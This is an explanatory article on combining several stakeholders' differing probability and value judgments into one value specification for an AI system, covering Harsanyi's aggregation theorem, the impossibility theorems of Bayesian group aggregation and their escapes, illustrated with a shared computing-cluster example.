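# Combining stakeholders' different probability judgments in one value specification for an AI system

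## Probabilities, values and group rankings: the background

Preference aggregation is the problem of combining the individual rankings of a group's members into one ranking of options for the group. It arises whenever several people share an artificial intelligence (AI) system, because the system works towards a single set of aims while the people may want different things. They may also disagree about how likely things are. Two departments can disagree about an order for new machines because they want different machines, or because only one of them trusts the supplier's delivery date. In practice, the two kinds of disagreement tend to occur together. Economists and philosophers have studied since the 1950s when a group can combine its members' values into a coherent ranking, and what happens when it must also combine their probability judgments.

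Here, a stakeholder is a person or body whose probabilities and values are meant to count in the group's ranking. A collective value specification is any statement, written or learned, of what an AI system should pursue on behalf of several stakeholders.

Suppose two research teams, one under Ana and the other under Ben, share a computing cluster. An AI system allots the cluster's spare time, and somebody has to tell it what to aim at. The simplest way is a written objective, a quantity to maximise, such as the number of experiments the two teams finish in a month. Another is a reward model, a learned function that scores the system's outputs. To build one, developers show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers and fit a function that predicts these choices. They then train the system to produce outputs with high scores, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from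 human feedback (RLHF). Ana and Ben would compare pairs of proposed schedules, and developers would fit one function to both people's choices. A third way is a written constitution, a document of principles in ordinary language ("share the time fairly unless both teams want otherwise") that developers train the system to follow. Finally, several principals, the people or bodies on whose instructions a system acts, can agree on a policy, a rule that fixes what the system does in each circumstance. These forms differ considerably in precision, but each leads the system to favour some options over others, and so amounts to a ranking, perhaps an incomplete one, on the group's behalf.

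### States, outcomes and options

Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should bear on choice, describes an uncertain choice in terms of states, outcomes and options. A state is a way the world may turn out, an outcome is what people care about, and an option assigns an outcome to every state. The statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of choice on this scheme in 1954. Mongin and Pivato use it in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* to set out what economists have learned about groups.

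For the cluster, the two possible states are that new chips arrive on time or that they arrive late. The spare time can all go to Ana's team, all go to Ben's, or be split between them. Ana values these three outcomes at 10, 0 and 6, and Ben values them at 0, 10 and 6, whether or not the chips are late. Ana is 80% sure that the chips will arrive on time, while Ben is 80% sure that they will arrive late.

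There are two options. Rule R gives all the time to Ana's team if the chips are on time and to Ben's team if they are late. Rule K always splits the time between the two teams.

To compare the rules, each of them can work out an expected utility: the sum, over states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome the option gives there. In symbols, if p(s) is a person's probability for state s, u their utility function and f(s) the outcome of option f in that state,

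EU(f) = p(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + … + p(sₖ)u(f(sₖ)).

Ana expects 8 from rule R (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) and 6 from rule K. Ben also expects 8 from R (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10) and 6 from K.

| | Chips on time | Chips late | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule R | Ana 10, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Rule K | Ana 6, Ben 6 | Ana 6, Ben 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each utility has a definite meaning in terms of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the usual method of measuring utilities, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The method fixes two numbers for the worst and best outcomes, here 0 and 10. We then ask Ana for the lowest chance of the best outcome, with the worst one otherwise, that she would accept in exchange for the split. If she answers 60%, the split has a utility of 6.

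This procedure measures how large the differences in value between a person's outcomes are relative to one another. It does not fix the zero or the unit of the scale, so Ana could multiply all her numbers by 4 and add 1 without changing any of her choices. For the same reason, it does not show whether Ana's 10 represents as much value as Ben's 10. Two people can rank every lottery the same way even if one would be delighted with the top outcome and the other would find it only the least bad.

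Savage showed how to derive probabilities, as well as utilities, from a person's choices. If the person's preferences between options satisfy Savage's seven axioms, then exactly one probability distribution over the states, together with a utility function on the outcomes, represents those preferences as expected utilities. These probabilities are subjective, and the axioms don't require Ana's to match Ben's. Economists call this theory subjective expected utility.

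### The unanimity principle

A natural starting point for the group's ranking of R and K is the unanimity principle, which requires the group to prefer one option to another if every stakeholder does, judging by their own probabilities and values. Economists call this the *ex ante* Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means that people judge before they learn the state. An indifference version requires the group to be indifferent whenever every member is. A stricter version requires the group to prefer an option if one member prefers it and all the others are indifferent.

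The principle reflects the idea that a group has no interests apart from those of its members, and a specification that overrode all of its stakeholders at once would be hard to defend to any of them. But the cluster example raises some doubt about it. Ana and Ben both prefer rule R, so the principle requires the group to prefer R. Yet their utilities under R total 10 whether the chips are on time (10 + 0) or late (0 + 10), while under rule K they total 12 in either case. Anyone who counts the two teams equally would therefore pick K, whatever they thought about the chips. Both leaders favour R because each expects to win. Compared with K, R gives the team whose leader guessed right 4 more and the other team 6 less. Agreement of this sort, which some authors call spurious unanimity, depends on two disagreements that happen to cancel out.

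### Harsanyi's theorem

The clash between unanimity and adding up is surprising because an older result shows that unanimity leads to adding up. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered lotteries, which are options whose descriptions include the chance of each outcome, as in roulette. Everybody therefore uses the same probabilities.

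He assumed, first, that each member's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list them in a common version. Completeness requires that any two lotteries be comparable, and transitivity that the comparisons never run in a circle. By independence, adding the same chance of some third lottery to both sides does not reverse a preference. Continuity excludes outcomes so good or so bad that no chance of them, however small, could be offset. Harsanyi's second premise imposes the same axioms on the group's ranking, and his third is the indifference version of unanimity. It follows that there are fixed numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery L,

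W(L) = a₁U₁(L) + … + aₙUₙ(L) + b,

where W is the group's utility and U₁ to Uₙ are the members'. The numbers a₁ to aₙ are the value weights, the fixed numbers by which stakeholders' utilities are multiplied before they are added.

These premises still allow negative weights, and Harsanyi remarked that ruling them out requires one more postulate. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) states that the indifference version of unanimity holds if and only if the group's utility is such a weighted sum, with weights of any sign. If the group must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, the weights are zero or positive.

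The cluster example shows how the proof works. Suppose that the time can also go unused, and that Ana and Ben both value this at 0. In one lottery, a fair coin decides which team gets everything. In another, the teams split the time with probability 5/6, and nobody gets any with probability 1/6. Ana and Ben each expect a utility of 5 from either lottery. Since both are indifferent between the lotteries, the group must be too. Let the group's utility be 0 for unused time, 10a if Ana's team gets everything, and 10b if Ben's team does. The coin toss is then worth 5a + 5b to the group. The other lottery is worth 5/6 of the group's utility for a split, so the two are equal only if that utility is 6a + 6b. This is Ana's utility for a split multiplied by a, plus Ben's multiplied by b. The argument reaches this weighted sum without assuming that groups should add utilities.

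The same reasoning works with more people and more outcomes. Each lottery gives a list of the members' expected utilities. Because the group is indifferent whenever all members are, its utility can depend only on this list. Because the group's utility is itself an expectation, its utility for a mixture of two lotteries must be the average of its utilities for the two, weighted by their proportions in the mixture. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that this additive form comes mainly from the addition and multiplication laws of probability. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out a mistake in Harsanyi's own proof, but many sound proofs have followed, including theirs.

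The argument also does not need the indifference version as a separate premise. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* derives it from the unanimity principle as defined above, provided that there are two options, C and D, such that everybody prefers C to D. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) Suppose everybody is indifferent between A and B. If a small chance of C is mixed into A and an equal chance of D into B, everybody prefers the first mixture, so the group must prefer it too, however small the chance. By continuity, the group cannot prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it cannot prefer A to B, so it must be indifferent.

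A group utility with a bonus for equality shows what the theorem rules out. Suppose the group adds Ana's and Ben's utilities, plus a bonus of 3 whenever the teams split the time. A split is then worth 15 to the group, and all the time for one team is worth 10. The group must choose between the coin toss and a lottery with a 75% chance of a split and a 25% chance that the time goes unused. Ana and Ben each expect 5 from the toss and 4.5 from the other lottery, so both prefer the toss. But the group's expected utility is 10 for the toss and 11.25 for the other lottery, so it picks the other lottery. The same post warns that an AI designer who adds a term for equality to the members' utilities risks building a system that acts against everyone's wishes. The arithmetic is right, though equality may also matter in ways that such a term doesn't capture.

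Harsanyi left the weights open, and the group's ranking can depend on them. Suppose that Ana and Ben agreed on an 80% chance that the chips arrive on time. Rule R would then be worth 8a + 2b to the group and rule K 6a + 6b, so the group would prefer R only if Ana's weight were more than twice Ben's. The totals of 10 and 12 also assume that the two scales are weighted equally. Rule K keeps the higher total in both states as long as each weight is less than one and a half times the other.

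Peitler and Schlag propose fixing the weights by setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, then adding. On the three original outcomes, this gives Ana and Ben equal weight, but the weights depend on which outcomes are included. If we add an outcome that Ana puts at −10 and Ben at 0, such as the loss of her team's archive, the range of Ana's scale doubles. Her gain from getting all the time instead of none then counts for half as much as Ben's, and rule R ranks above K if the chips are late. Peitler and Schlag accept this dependence on context and offer two versions of their rule, one using only the feasible outcomes and one using all conceivable ones.

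*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) reports the economist Amartya Sen's objection that a derivation of utilitarianism should fix the weights independently of the particular utilities used. Sen also doubted that numbers derived from choices between lotteries measure how well off people are. This second objection is perhaps less pressing for somebody drafting a specification, since the theorem constrains the group's ranking whatever the utilities measure. The first still applies, because somebody has to choose the weights and the axioms give no basis for choosing them.

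In a note to his 1955 paper, Harsanyi explained that by social preferences he always meant one individual's judgments about social welfare. The group's ranking in this sense is one observer's ranking, so different observers may arrive at different weights. A specification for an AI system will use its drafters' weights unless the stakeholders settle them in some other way.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the group violates the unanimity principle only slightly, its utility stays close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But the proof assumed that Ana and Ben agreed on the probabilities of the coin toss and the 5/6 chance, and the theorem fails when members' probabilities differ, as they do with the chips.

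### Why want an expected utility at all

Harsanyi's second premise is the least obvious. People may be rational or try to be, but it is less clear why a group's ranking should obey the axioms.

One reason is consistency, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard single-agent argument, the money pump. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C, will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A. They end up where they started, minus the fee, and can repeat the cycle. Committees may escape this because they meet rarely and remember the last meeting. An AI system that reallocates computing time every few minutes makes all of the group's choices itself, and a cyclic ranking could lead it to waste hours of the cluster's time on swaps that benefit nobody. This argument supports transitivity, but the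 other axioms need their own arguments. Completeness is especially contentious, since many philosophers hold that a rational agent may simply have no view on how two very different options compare. Harsanyi had few doubts about the postulates he needed, which he called "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions" in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978). Peitler and Schlag give a more modest reason, that a method that starts from rational individuals should preserve that rationality in the group.

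The other reason is practical, in that training and planning methods generally need a number to maximise, and an expected utility supplies one for every option, including options nobody thought of when writing the specification. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on RLHF with users who want different things, cites Harsanyi's theorem, with an added requirement to treat users symmetrically, as grounds for a reward model that sums the users' utilities. Maximising expected social welfare then means maximising the expected sum. The theorem supports this only loosely because, as the paper notes, its utilities concern definite outcomes, whereas the theorem is about lotteries. Many different utility scales fit the same ranking of definite outcomes. Ana would make the same choices among the three allocations whether she valued the split at 6 or at 3, but with Ben's utilities unchanged, the lower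 value would reduce the total for rule K from 12 to 9, below the 10 for rule R.

Critics object that a group, unlike a person, need not be rational in this sense, because it may owe its members fairness as well as good results. Ana and Ben might think it fairer to toss a coin for the time than to give it to either team outright, but a ranking by expected utility can't place the toss above both of its possible results.

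## How to test whether a group's ranking can be an expected utility

Ana and Ben disagree about the chips but can still agree about a fair coin, so part of Harsanyi's result still holds. If the group respects unanimity and ranks options by expected utility, its score for an option must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with each member using their own probabilities. This weighted sum must also be an expected utility under one probability distribution and one utility function. Often no such pair exists, but we can calculate whether one does for a particular group.

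### From unanimity to a table of scores

Suppose that an option can assign to each state either an outcome or a lottery over outcomes whose chances everybody accepts. Economists take this set-up from Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, who introduced it in 1963. If a fair coin decides between two options, Ana, Ben and the group each value the toss halfway between the two, whatever probabilities they use for the chips, so the argument behind Harsanyi's theorem runs as before. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, states the result for any number of people. Under the indifference version of unanimity, the group's expected utility for every option f is

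G(f) = w₁EU₁(f) + … + wₙEUₙ(f) + b,

where w₁ to wₙ are the value weights. The weights are all positive if the group satisfies the indifference version and also prefers an option whenever one member does and the others are indifferent.

An option that gives outcome x in state s contributes w₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x) to this total. Call this number the score of x in s. If the group has a probability distribution p and a utility function U of its own, the same outcome contributes p(s)U(x) to its expected utility. The two totals must agree for every option, so they must change by the same amount when we replace the outcome in one state and leave the other states alone. This gives the test:

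w₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x) = p(s)U(x) + k(s) for every state s and outcome x.

The number k(s) can depend on the state but not on the outcome. It appears because utilities have no fixed zero, and it cancels when we compare two outcomes in the same state. The gap between the scores of x and y in state s must therefore equal p(s) times U(x) − U(y). This means that all the gaps must grow or shrink by the same factor from one state to another, and none may change sign. If the gaps meet these conditions, the group has a probability and a utility, and we can calculate both from the table.

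With a weight of 1 for each team leader, the cluster has these scores:

| Outcome | Score if chips on time | Score if chips late |
|---|---|---|
| All to Ana's team | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 |
| All to Ben's team | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Split | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6 | 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 6 |

"All to Ana" scores 6 more than "all to Ben" if the chips are on time and 6 less if they are late. A single utility function would have to rank Ana's team above Ben's in one state and below it in the other. No utility function can do this, because probabilities can't be negative, so the cluster fails the test.

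Changing the weights doesn't help unless one of them is zero. If Ana's weight is 5 and Ben's is 1, "all to Ana" beats "all to Ben" by 38 if the chips are on time and by 2 if they are late. But it beats the split by 14.8 if they are on time and loses to it by 0.8 if they are late. If Ana's weight is a and Ben's is b, the gaps in the two columns are proportional only if 12ab = 0, so a or b must be zero. With b = 0, the table factorises into Ana's probabilities and Ana's utilities.

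### Why disagreement about both breaks the test

For two people and two states, Mongin and Pivato explain the failure by counting terms. The members' side of the equation has four terms (two people times two states), and the group's side has two. The sides can match for every option if one person has no weight, because two of the four terms then vanish. Otherwise the four terms must combine into two products, which requires the members to share a common factor, either the same probabilities or the same utilities.

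The general proof is short. Adding the test equation up over all states gives U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) plus a constant, because everybody's probabilities sum to 1. So the group's utility for outcomes is the weighted sum that Harsanyi found. Putting this back into the test and comparing x with some fixed outcome y leaves

w₁[p₁(s) − p(s)][u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + wₙ[pₙ(s) − p(s)][uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)] = 0

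for every s and x. Now suppose that the utilities are linearly independent, in the sense that nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. (Mathematicians call this affine independence.) Then the sum can be zero for every outcome only if each coefficient wᵢ[pᵢ(s) − p(s)] is zero. Everyone with a non-zero weight must therefore have exactly the group's probabilities, and so the same probabilities as each other.

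Mongin points out that the members' utilities are independent exactly when, for each member, there are two lotteries such that this member prefers one and everybody else finds them equally good. For Ana, these could be the split and a draw that gives all the time to Ben's team with a 60% chance and to hers with a 40% chance. Ben values both at 6, while Ana values the split at 6 and the draw at 4.

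Consider an option that leads to the split if the chips are on time and to the draw if they are late. Ana is indifferent between this option and a roulette wheel that gives the split with an 80% chance and the draw otherwise. Ben is also indifferent, since he expects 6 either way, so the group must be indifferent too. If Ana has any weight, the group does not value the split and the draw equally, so it can be indifferent only if its own probability that the chips arrive on time is 80%. The mirror-image bet, with a draw that favours Ana's team by 60 to 40, shows that if Ben has any weight, the group's probability must be 20%. The group can't have both probabilities, so either Ana or Ben has no weight.

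A group whose members all have the same utility function u passes the test, because the score of x in s is [w₁p₁(s) + … + wₙpₙ(s)]u(x), which is already a product. Dividing the bracket by the sum of the weights gives a weighted average of the members' probabilities, which the group can use with the utility u. Suppose Ben also wanted Ana's team to get the time, and valued the three outcomes exactly as Ana does. With equal weights, the group would put the chance of punctual chips at 50%, and its ranking would respect every unanimous preference.

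A parallel result holds when the members' probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that nobody's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. We can set every utility to zero at y and pick an outcome x where U(x) is not zero. Dividing the test equation by U(x) then gives p as a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with coefficient wᵢuᵢ(x)/U(x) for member i. Independence allows only one such sum, so each coefficient is the same for every such x. Hence everyone with a non-zero weight has a utility function proportional to the group's.

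In a 1993 working paper, *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin attributes the problem to an overdetermined constraint. The group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probability a weighted sum of their probabilities. Multiplying the two sums produces cross terms, such as Ana's probability times Ben's utility, which unanimity does not allow.

### How the dictator appears

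A dictator is a stakeholder whose ranking the group must follow whatever the others think. The bets above lead to a dictator in one step, but they rely on exact indifference. To see how much power ordinary strict preferences would give one person, we can replace the split with a compromise worth c to each team leader, where c is between 5 and 8. (Better scheduling software might let the teams share machines with little loss.) Rule K now always uses the compromise. Ana and Ben still expect 8 from rule R and only c from K, so both prefer R.

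Let the group give Ana a weight of w and Ben a weight of 1 − w, and let q be its probability that the chips arrive on time. The compromise is then worth c to the group, all the time for Ana's team 10w, and all the time for Ben's team 10(1 − w). Rule R is worth

10[qw + (1 − q)(1 − w)].

Suppose q stays between 0.2 and 0.8, as any average of the two members' probabilities does. If Ana has the larger weight, the group values R most when q = 0.8, at 2 + 6w. The group can prefer R to K only if this value exceeds c, so w must exceed (c − 2)/6. If Ben has the larger weight, the same bound applies to his.

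If the compromise is worth 6, like the original split, the larger weight must exceed two thirds. At c = 7.4 it must exceed 0.9, and the bound tends to 1 as c approaches 8. As c rises, the group's probability must also move towards that of the person with the larger weight. Even with all the weight on Ana, R is worth only 10q to the group, so at c = 7.4 the group must put the chance of the chips arriving on time above 74%. If the group averages the two probabilities to get 50%, R is worth 5 whatever the weights are, and the group ranks the compromise above R even though both members prefer R.

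A group with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can prefer R to the original split, so one pair of rules alone does not create a dictator. The dictator appears because unanimity applies to every pair of options, including those in which the compromise is only slightly worse than R. Rule R is the case of spurious unanimity from the background section, and Mongin and Pivato maintain that every proof of the impossibility must use such a case.

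### What the theorems of 1979, 1989 and 1995 prove

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described the difficulty in 1968, using the example of a panel of experts who advise a neutral decision maker. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* gives a variant with two options, x and y. Alice thinks the first of two states has a probability of 20%, and Bob thinks 70%. Alice's expected utility is 4.4 for x and 5.0 for y, and Bob's is 4.1 for x and 6.9 for y, so both prefer y. But if the decision maker averages their probabilities and averages their utilities, x has an expected utility of 6 and y only 4.45. Averaging, the most obvious way to combine the two experts' views, therefore reverses a choice on which they agree. The problem might be only with this formula, and the later theorems address whether any other does better.

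Raiffa's discussion prompted the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser to study procedures in general. A profile is a complete list of the members' probabilities and values, and a procedure must give an answer for many profiles. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs* (1979), they require the group's probabilities to depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on their values. If all members have the same probabilities, the group must adopt them. The whole procedure must also guarantee Pareto optimality, which means at least that the group never chooses an option when all its members prefer another. They prove that only dictatorial procedures for probabilities meet these conditions.

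Separating probabilities from values is a demanding condition. A procedure that turns 80% and 20% into 50% must do so without any information about values, and the 50% must then work for whatever values people have, including those that make a compromise worth 7.4 to both. According to Mongin and Pivato, Hylland and Zeckhauser also assume a version of Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from voting theory under which the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. A drafter could reasonably object to either condition and hope to avoid their result.

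The 1989 theorem removes that hope, at least for two people. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish considered a single pair of people with fixed preferences, in a setting like Anscombe and Aumann's, where outcomes can be lotteries. They assumed no procedure and no separation. Mongin gives the full two-person result. Suppose the two people's probabilities differ, and their utilities are neither the same nor exactly opposed after allowing for different units and zeros. If the group must prefer whatever both people prefer, its ranking must be identical to that of one of them. If the group must only be indifferent whenever both people are, there can also be an inverse dictator, whose ranking the group reverses. If the group must also prefer an option whenever one person prefers it and the other is indifferent, no expected-utility ranking is possible.

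The cluster example shows that even a dictator fails in this last case. Ana assigns a value of 6 to both the split and the draw that favours her team by 60 to 40, while Ben prefers the split. A group that follows Ana is indifferent between them, so it ignores Ben's preference even though Ana has none.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the argument to any number of people and to Savage's theory, again for a single profile. Savage's options contain no lotteries with agreed chances, but his axioms make the set of states rich enough that people can divide any event they consider possible into parts of ever smaller probability. Mixing options over these parts replaces the coin tosses. Like the two proofs above, the theorem has separate conclusions for probabilities and values. If the members' utilities are independent, the group's probabilities must be those of one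 member, a probability dictator. If the members' probabilities are independent, the group's utility function must be that of one member, a utility dictator (or its inverse, under the indifference version alone). If both are independent, one member dictates both. These conclusions hold under the indifference version of unanimity, and also when the group must prefer whatever everybody prefers. Under the strictest version, independent utilities require everyone to have the same probabilities, and independent probabilities require everyone to have the same utilities.

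| Theorem | Setting | Unanimity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) | Procedure for many profiles; probabilities and values combined separately | Shared probabilities stand; Pareto optimality | A dictator over probabilities |
| Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) | One profile of two people; outcomes can be lotteries | Group follows shared strict preferences | The group's ranking is one person's |
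| Same | Same | One preference decides if the other person is indifferent | No ranking possible |
| Mongin (1995) | One profile of any size; events divisible without limit | Indifference version, or shared strict preferences | A dictator over probabilities if utilities are independent, over values if probabilities are |
| Same | Same | One preference decides if all others are indifferent | No ranking possible unless probabilities (or utilities) coincide |

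The word "dictator" is a little too strong for the single-profile results. Metschl defines a dictator as someone whose probabilities or utilities become society's "no matter what the other individuals' beliefs and preferences may be", but a theorem about one profile shows only that the group's ranking coincides with one member's in that profile. A rule that followed Ana this month and Ben the next, after their opinions had changed, would be consistent with such a theorem. Hylland and Zeckhauser's dictator does meet Metschl's definition, since their procedure adopts the same person's probabilities in every profile. For a specification that developers write once for known stakeholders, the single-profile result is perhaps bad enough, because the specification would encode one person's ranking and present it as everyone's.

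The independence conditions also matter, and Mongin notes that without them other solutions may exist. For example, if the cluster offered no split, Ana's utility would be 10 minus Ben's. With weights of 5 and 1, the table would then factorise, but the group's probability of punctual chips would be 95%, well above even Ana's estimate.

The exceptions seem more plausible with three people. Suppose a third person, Cara, values giving all the time to Ana's team at 10, giving it all to Ben's at 0 and the split at 5. Like Ben, she puts the chance of punctual chips at 20%. Her weight is 2, and the others have a weight of 1 each. "All to Ana" now beats "all to Ben" by 10 in both states, and the split beats "all to Ben" by 6 in both. The group passes the test if its probability of punctual chips is 50%, and nobody dictates. But if Cara changes her probability to 25%, the group fails unless her weight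 rises to 2.4. Nobody would choose weights for that reason, so solutions like this one show that the theorem needs its conditions but are little help to a drafter.

### A checklist for a real group

Some disagreements about probability can be resolved before the test begins. Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information will have the same beliefs. In support, Metschl cites Aumann's result that people who started from the same probabilities can't still disagree if their current probabilities are common knowledge among them. Stakeholders who can exchange their evidence about the chips should therefore do so first. But Metschl also observes that decisions often can't wait until everyone agrees, and that the information needed to settle the matter may not exist. For the disagreements that remain, a drafter can proceed as follows.

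1. List the states and the outcomes. Describe each outcome fully enough that nobody's utility for it depends on the state. If Ana needs the spare time less when the chips are late, "all to Ana" is really two outcomes. Dropping this requirement changes the result, as the next section explains.

2. Record each stakeholder's probabilities and utilities separately. A list of preferences between options isn't enough, because Ana and Ben rank R and K in the same way for opposite reasons.

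3. Compare the probabilities. If everyone gives every relevant state the same probability, the weighted sum of utilities passes the test with any weights, and the work is done.

4. If the probabilities differ, put the utilities on a common scale by giving the same two outcomes the values 0 and 10 for everyone. If the remaining numbers also match, and everyone ranks those two outcomes the same way, the group can average the probabilities.

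5. If people differ on both counts, fill in the table of scores with the weights that the group intends to use. A pair of outcomes that changes places between two states settles the matter. If no pair does, check that the gaps between outcomes keep the same proportions in every state.

6. If a group of three or more passes although its members differ on both counts, change one probability by a few points and run the test again. A pass that depends on the exact numbers, as Cara's does, won't survive the errors in anybody's estimates.

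7. Repeat the test when important evidence arrives. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, distinguishes static rationality, which is having expected-utility preferences at one moment, from dynamic rationality, which also requires these preferences to change correctly as evidence comes in. The test covers only the static kind.

8. If the group fails, estimate how much the failure costs. The theorems apply to a disagreement of one percentage point as much as to one of sixty, but the stakes differ. Suppose the group weights Ana and Ben equally and uses a probability of 50%. It will then choose any compromise worth slightly more than 5 over rule R, from which each of them expects 8, so each can lose almost 3 by their own reckoning. If Ana were 55% sure that the chips would arrive on time and Ben 55% sure that they would be late, each would expect 5.5 from R, and the same policy could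 cost each of them at most 0.5.

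## Which weaker assumptions remove the impossibility and which do not

The theorems derive a dictator from unanimity only by also assuming that utilities stay the same from state to state, that the group's ranking obeys the independence axiom or its counterpart in Savage's theory, and that the group can compare any two options. Economists have questioned each of these additional assumptions, so a drafter who wants to keep the full unanimity principle can ask whether dropping one of them would let both Ana and Ben influence the group's ranking.

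### Utilities that depend on the state

The cluster failed the test because no single utility function fits both columns of its table of scores. If the group may use a different utility function in each state, the table can define the group's ranking. With equal weights, rule R scores 8 + 8 = 16 and rule K scores 6 + 6 = 12, so the group prefers R, as both leaders do. Mongin shows that this works whatever the members' preferences are. A sum of their expected utilities with positive weights satisfies every version of unanimity, and any state-dependent ranking that respects unanimity must be such a weighted sum. Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, prove a similar result in Savage's theory.

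Values often depend on the state. Mongin and Pivato give the example of someone who cares how income is distributed but would stop caring if extreme warming had nearly destroyed life on earth. In the cluster, however, Ana and Ben value the outcomes in the same way whether or not the chips are late. The group's utilities vary with the state only because Ana's utilities get four times the weight of Ben's in the scores if the chips are on time, and a quarter of the weight if they are late. The group therefore favours the team whose leader guessed right, though neither leader thinks a correct guess makes computing time more valuable.

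The group also loses any definite probability of its own, or as Mongin puts it, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox." To get utilities from the scores, we divide each column by the probability of its state, and any positive probabilities will do. If we choose a 50% probability that the chips are on time, "all to Ana" has a utility of 16 when they are on time and 4 when they are late. If we choose 80%, "all to Ana" has a utility of 10 in both states, while "all to Ben" has a utility of 2.5 when the chips are on time and 40 when they are late. Both choices rank every option in the same way, so nobody could say how likely the group thinks the chips are to be on time, or correct that probability using the supplier's record.

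In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a way to recover the missing probabilities. We ask people how they would rank the options if they put the chance of punctual chips at some fixed figure, such as 50%. Their answers reveal their utilities in each state, and we can then infer their actual probabilities by comparing these answers with their actual rankings. The impossibility returns when Mongin applies this method to the group as well and requires the group's hypothetical ranking to respect unanimity too.

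The cluster example shows why. If everyone uses 50%, unanimity makes the group's utility in each state a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities, with the same weights in both states. But in the actual ranking, the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's is sixteen times as large when the chips are on time as when they are late. Dividing a column by a probability doesn't change this ratio, because it scales both weights by the same factor. So no probability can reconcile the two rankings unless one person has no weight.

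Mongin's general result applies only to states where the members' utilities are independent. He imagines two people on holiday. In good weather, one prefers rock climbing to canoeing and is indifferent between a picnic and a swim, while the other cares only about the choice between the picnic and the swim. In bad weather, both find all four equally good, so the theorem doesn't apply to the probabilities of different kinds of bad weather. Mongin also concedes that people may find it meaningless to ask what they would prefer if they held different probabilities.

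The state-dependent solution is easier to defend if a subjective probability is only a weight in a formula that describes someone's choices. Sprumont (2018) observes that giving up unanimity is dangerous where no subjective probability can be wrong. This defence seems weak for the chips, because a supplier's past deliveries are evidence about the next one. It may be stronger for questions on which nobody has evidence.

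Two of Savage's axioms, P3 and P4, keep values separate from states. P3 requires the group to rank outcomes the same way whichever event occurs, and P4 requires it to choose which event to bet on without regard to the prize. Chambers and Hayashi argue that each conflicts with the strict version of unanimity, under which the group follows one member if the others are indifferent.

The cluster example gives a quick proof for P4. Suppose that Ana's team gets all the cluster time if the group wins its bet, and that the time goes unused if the group loses. Ana would rather bet on punctual chips and Ben doesn't care, so the group must bet on punctual chips. Now suppose that Ben's team gets the time instead. Ben would rather bet on late chips and Ana doesn't care, so the group must bet on late chips. No single probability of punctual chips can justify both choices.

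### Rankings that violate independence

This proof does not use the sure-thing principle, Savage's best-known axiom and his counterpart to independence. The principle states that when we compare two options, we can ignore any state in which they lead to the same outcome. People often violate it when they are unsure of the probabilities, and economists have developed many theories of choice without it. In one, a cautious person considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected utility in that range. A group might hope to respect unanimity by ranking its options using one of these theories.

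The conflict with unanimity remains if the group accepts statewise dominance, a much weaker requirement. Statewise dominance means that the group prefers one option to another if it leads to a better outcome in every state. With equal weights, rule K leads to a better outcome for the group than rule R in both states, so dominance requires the group to prefer K, whatever its attitude to uncertainty, but unanimity requires it to prefer R.

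Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, assumes that every member and the group have complete, transitive and continuous rankings that satisfy statewise dominance, and requires independence only for lotteries with known chances. He proves that if the members' utilities are also independent and the group respects the strict version of unanimity, then the members and the group must all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities. Zuber reports that Mongin and Pivato independently reached the same conclusion in 2015, in a framework that also covers problems other than uncertainty.

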